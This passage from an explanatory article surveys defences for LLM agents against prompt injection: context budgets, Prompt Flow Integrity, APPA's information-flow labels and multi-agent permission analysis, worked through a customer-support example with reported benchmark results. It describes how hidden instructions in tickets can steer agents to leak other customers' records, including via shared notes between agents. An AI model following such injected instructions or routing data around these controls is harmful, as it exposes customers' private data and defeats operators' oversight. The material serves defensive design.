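| Or instead the record of customer 42 | Customer 42, reviewer | Reviewer |

In the normal case, the agent can use `reply_send` to answer customer 17. After it reads customer 42's record, it can't send anything to either customer. The injection has steered the agent, but the record stays inside the company. The rule would also make `web_fetch` harmless once the agent has read a record, because no record's budget includes the web.

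This automates the restriction that the support desk could adopt from the Chinese Wall policy. It works only if there is a reliable way to identify who sent the ticket and answering the ticket never requires another customer's record.

The agent also has to start each ticket with an empty context. Otherwise, if it read a ticket from customer 42 after answering customer 17, it could no longer reply to anyone. Jiang and colleagues found that starting afresh for each task reduced the share of cases wrongly blocked from 45% to 20% in their hardest harmless scenarios.

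The budget controls where the record goes, but the ticket's text still influences the agent's decisions. If the agent could issue refunds, an attacker could use a ticket to ask for an undeserved one. The deployer could leave refunds out of the ticket's budget, but then no agent that had read a ticket could issue refunds.

### Separating outside text from decisions

Prompt Flow Integrity, Kim and colleagues' proposed defence, splits the agent in two. One part, the trusted agent, receives the user's request and holds all the permissions. The software treats tool results as untrusted unless the deployer or user says otherwise, and replaces each untrusted result with a placeholder such as `#DATA0`. The trusted agent can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the result it stands for.

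If the trusted agent needs a fact from the hidden text, such as the date of a conference, it sends a question to the untrusted agent. The untrusted agent reads the text but by default has no tools, and its answer comes back as another placeholder. An instruction in the text can therefore mislead the untrusted agent but can't reach the trusted agent, which has the permissions.

The software alerts the user when the contents of a placeholder would enter a privileged tool call or the final answer. It also alerts the user when the trusted agent asks to read untrusted text and act on it, as it must if the user has told it to follow an installation guide.

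Kim and colleagues tested this with four models from 2024. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39% to 81% of tasks with an ordinary agent and in none with Prompt Flow Integrity. But they count an attack as a failure whenever the user gets an alert, although the user might then approve the action. Prompt Flow Integrity raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks about every call. In one comparison, the agent with Prompt Flow Integrity completed 61.86% of tasks without a successful attack. The ordinary agent did so in only 12.37% of tasks, though it completed 81.44% if successful attacks are ignored. When Prompt Flow Integrity failed a task that the ordinary agent completed, it was mostly because the models handled the placeholders badly, and newer models might handle them better.

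This design suits the support desk poorly because every task begins with an outsider's text. The trusted agent can't answer a question it isn't allowed to read, so almost every ticket would cause an alert. A person who has to approve every alert might as well check the drafts from `reply_draft` instead. The design also wouldn't help in the GitHub case if the user trusted their own files, since the leak involves no untrusted text.

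### The cost of labels that only tighten

ChainCaps' context budget can shrink during a task but never grow. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, examine what this does to an agent's usefulness. They label the agent's context with a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read the data and *t* is its level of trust. When the agent reads something labelled (*R′*, *t′*), the label becomes

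(*R* ∩ *R′*, min(*t*, *t′*))

The label's set of readers can only shrink, and its trust level can only fall. If a call fails because the label is too restrictive, then provably nothing else the agent reads can make it permissible. An agent that opens one public web page may therefore be unable to update an internal database for the rest of the session.

A better arrangement of tools and agents helps only partly. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how such labels spread. The loss of usefulness correlated closely with how the agents were connected (up to 0.96) and also depended on how the tools were divided. They conclude that no arrangement fully prevents the loss, so deployers also need ways to lift labels.

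APPA gives a blocked agent four ways to continue:

- If the call requires an earlier step, the agent can complete that step first.
- A person or a program with the authority to do so can approve that exact call, once.
- A trusted program can transform the data, for example by removing personal details.
- A temporary copy of the agent can do the risky reading in a separate branch, and the main agent's label stays as it was.

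In one example, a support agent has to read a public issue tracker and then update internal databases. A temporary copy of the agent reads the tracker and returns only a ticket number, plus a severity and a component chosen from fixed lists. The software discards everything else the copy has read, so the main agent can still write to the databases. If the main agent later needs to issue a large refund, it asks a manager, whose approval covers only that refund.

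A fixed format limits what an attacker can pass on, but it doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. A hidden instruction could make the copy report the highest severity for a trivial problem. The deployer has to decide whether the main agent may trust such values.

APPA also checks each call against the label the context would have after the call. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. When the call begins, the agent hasn't read anything confidential, so a check against the current label would allow the email.

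Kravchenko and colleagues measured how strict labels affect task completion on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows. With APPA, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs. This fell to 56.5% without the temporary copies and to 35.0% when APPA no longer suggested ways around a block. No attack succeeded in any version, so the security came from the labels, while the recovery methods helped the agent complete more runs.

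APPA did far better on this benchmark than two configurations of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of runs and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. But the researchers wrote the FIDES policies, which couldn't express several of the restrictions that Bench-Corp tests, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES in general. No attacks succeeded against APPA, but that is also limited evidence because the runs repeat a small number of tasks.

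### Grants spread over several agents

Dividing tools among several agents can still leave dangerous combinations. Under Spera's criterion, when each agent's tools are safe on their own, the group is unsafe if and only if the agents' pooled tools contain a minimal unsafe set. A deployer can check this by computing one closure for the pooled tools, as if a single agent held them all.

Suppose the support desk has two agents, which exchange messages through a shared notes file that both can read and write. The intake agent has `ticket_read` and the records agent has `file_read`. The intake agent writes the customer's question in the notes, the records agent adds the answer, and an employee replies to the customer. Then the deployer grants `reply_send` to the intake agent so that it can confirm that a ticket has arrived:

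| | Intake agent | Records agent | Pooled tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | `ticket_read` | `file_read` | Safe |
| After the grant | `ticket_read`, `reply_send` | `file_read` | Unsafe |

After the grant, a hidden instruction in a ticket can pass through the notes to the records agent, which looks up another customer and writes that customer's record in the notes. The intake agent then reads the notes and sends the record out. The grant makes the records agent dangerous without changing its permissions. A reviewer who looks only at the intake agent would still approve the grant, because `ticket_read` and `reply_send` are safe together.

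Pooling ignores how the agents communicate. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, represents communication as an influence graph. One agent has an arrow to another only if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages directly. Parisel treats direct messages as running both ways, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own capabilities and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents.

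An arrow's strength also has to equal or exceed a threshold, *θ*. Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions and teams and defines the distance between two different resources as

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0, and *F* ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are. When two agents share a file, the strength of the arrow is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering belong to the same division, so *D* = 1. With *F* = 1.75, the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.22, which is also the threshold. Two resources in the same finance team have *D* = 3 and a distance of about 0.014, which is below the threshold, so agents that share only these get no arrow.

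A system satisfies "least autonomy" if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a set limit, the deployer has approved every arrow, and agents cannot combine their powers in forbidden ways, such as when one agent influences another that approves its requests.

That last case could arise if the support desk replaced its human reviewer with an AI agent. If the reviewing agent consults notes that the drafting agent can write, the drafting agent can influence the approval of its own drafts. The two roles would still look properly separated in a list of each agent's permissions, because one agent writes drafts and the other approves them.

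The distance measure suits the support desk less well. Tickets, records, notes and replies might all belong to one team at depth 3. The distances would then be at most 2/128, or about 0.016, and with Parisel's example threshold the graph would have no arrows between the two agents. The graph would miss the leak because the measure reflects how far apart resources are in the company, not what an attacker could do with them. A threshold of zero would keep every arrow. Parisel presents the method as a way to find configurations that deserve review, and hasn't tested it on real systems.

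### When pooling overstates the risk

After the intake agent receives `reply_send`, the real danger depends on who can pass notes to whom:

| Direction of the notes | Can a private record leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Intake agent to records agent only | No, because the record can't get back to the intake agent |
| Records agent to intake agent only | Yes, if the records agent writes it in the notes |
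| Both | Yes, including any record the attacker asks for |

Spera's criterion marks all four cases as unsafe, so it overstates the risk in the first two. Parisel's effective autonomy, even with a threshold of zero, would correct only the first. When the intake agent can write to the records agent, the intake agent's effective autonomy includes all three tools, even though the record cannot reach the intake agent. Parisel describes the measure as a deliberate worst case.

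A deployer can get all four cases right by adapting Spera's rules to record which agent has what. Each arrow from one agent to another becomes a rule that the second can get any outside text or private data the first has. A leak requires one agent to have outside text, a private record and a way to send data out. If notes go only from intake to records, the records agent gets the outside text and the record but can't send data out. If notes go in the other direction, the intake agent gets all three. *SafeFlow* (2026) similarly tracks labels through a multi-agent workflow while the agents run, and rejects outputs that its fixed set of labels doesn't cover.

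Pooling also overstates the risk when a channel carries very little information. If the records agent can answer only whether a parcel has arrived, it can't write a whole record in the notes. But an agent that can ask unlimited questions may still extract a record piece by piece, so the deployer should also limit the number of answers.

These refinements depend on a complete list of channels. Two agents that never exchange messages may still share a calendar, a folder or a mailbox. Pooling is a sensible first check because it doesn't depend on that list. If the pooled tools are safe under complete rules, no channel between the agents can make them unsafe. If they're unsafe, the deployer can look for missing arrows that separate the tools, but must check again before granting either agent access to anything shared. In the second case in the table, letting the intake agent read the notes would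 open the attack path, although that permission would look like one of the most harmless on the list.
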